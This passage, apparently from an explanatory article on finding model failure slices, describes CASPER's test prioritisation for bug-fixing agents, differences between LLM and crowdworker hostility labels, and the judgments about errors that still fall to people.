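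For AI agents, running the tests can be a large part of the cost. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fix reported software faults, and uses slices to decide which tests to repeat after a developer changes an agent's model or instructions. It groups the tests by how the agent behaved, for example how it moved between reading code, editing it and checking the result, and favours groups in which the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them.

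This ranking found the affected groups sooner than a random order did. It saves computation, but the developer still has to write a program that extracts the behaviour from each agent's records. The system also compares the files the agent edited with those in a known correct repair, so someone must already have fixed every fault.

### Decisions that software leaves to people

Someone still has to decide what counts as an error. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of about 26,000 comments as hostile to immigrants when it received the same two questions as the crowdworkers, and 30.2% when the researchers put everything into one question. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 marked 30.6% when given the two questions. A developer looking for failure modes could get different slices from each set of labels, and would need human labels to choose between them. Hakimi and colleagues therefore recommend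 keeping people as evaluators even where language models supply the training labels.

People also have to decide which failures matter. Slice Finder gives priority to large slices, but a few missed cases of collapsed lung may do more harm than many small mistakes.

Finally, someone has to notice what is missing from the data. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a slice discovery system for images, warns that a statistical search may miss rare failure modes and that automatically generated explanations may be incomplete. If a test set has no reviews in Spanish, neither Domino nor Edisa can group the errors a model would make on them. A person who knows that some customers write in Spanish could test a few such reviews in minutes.
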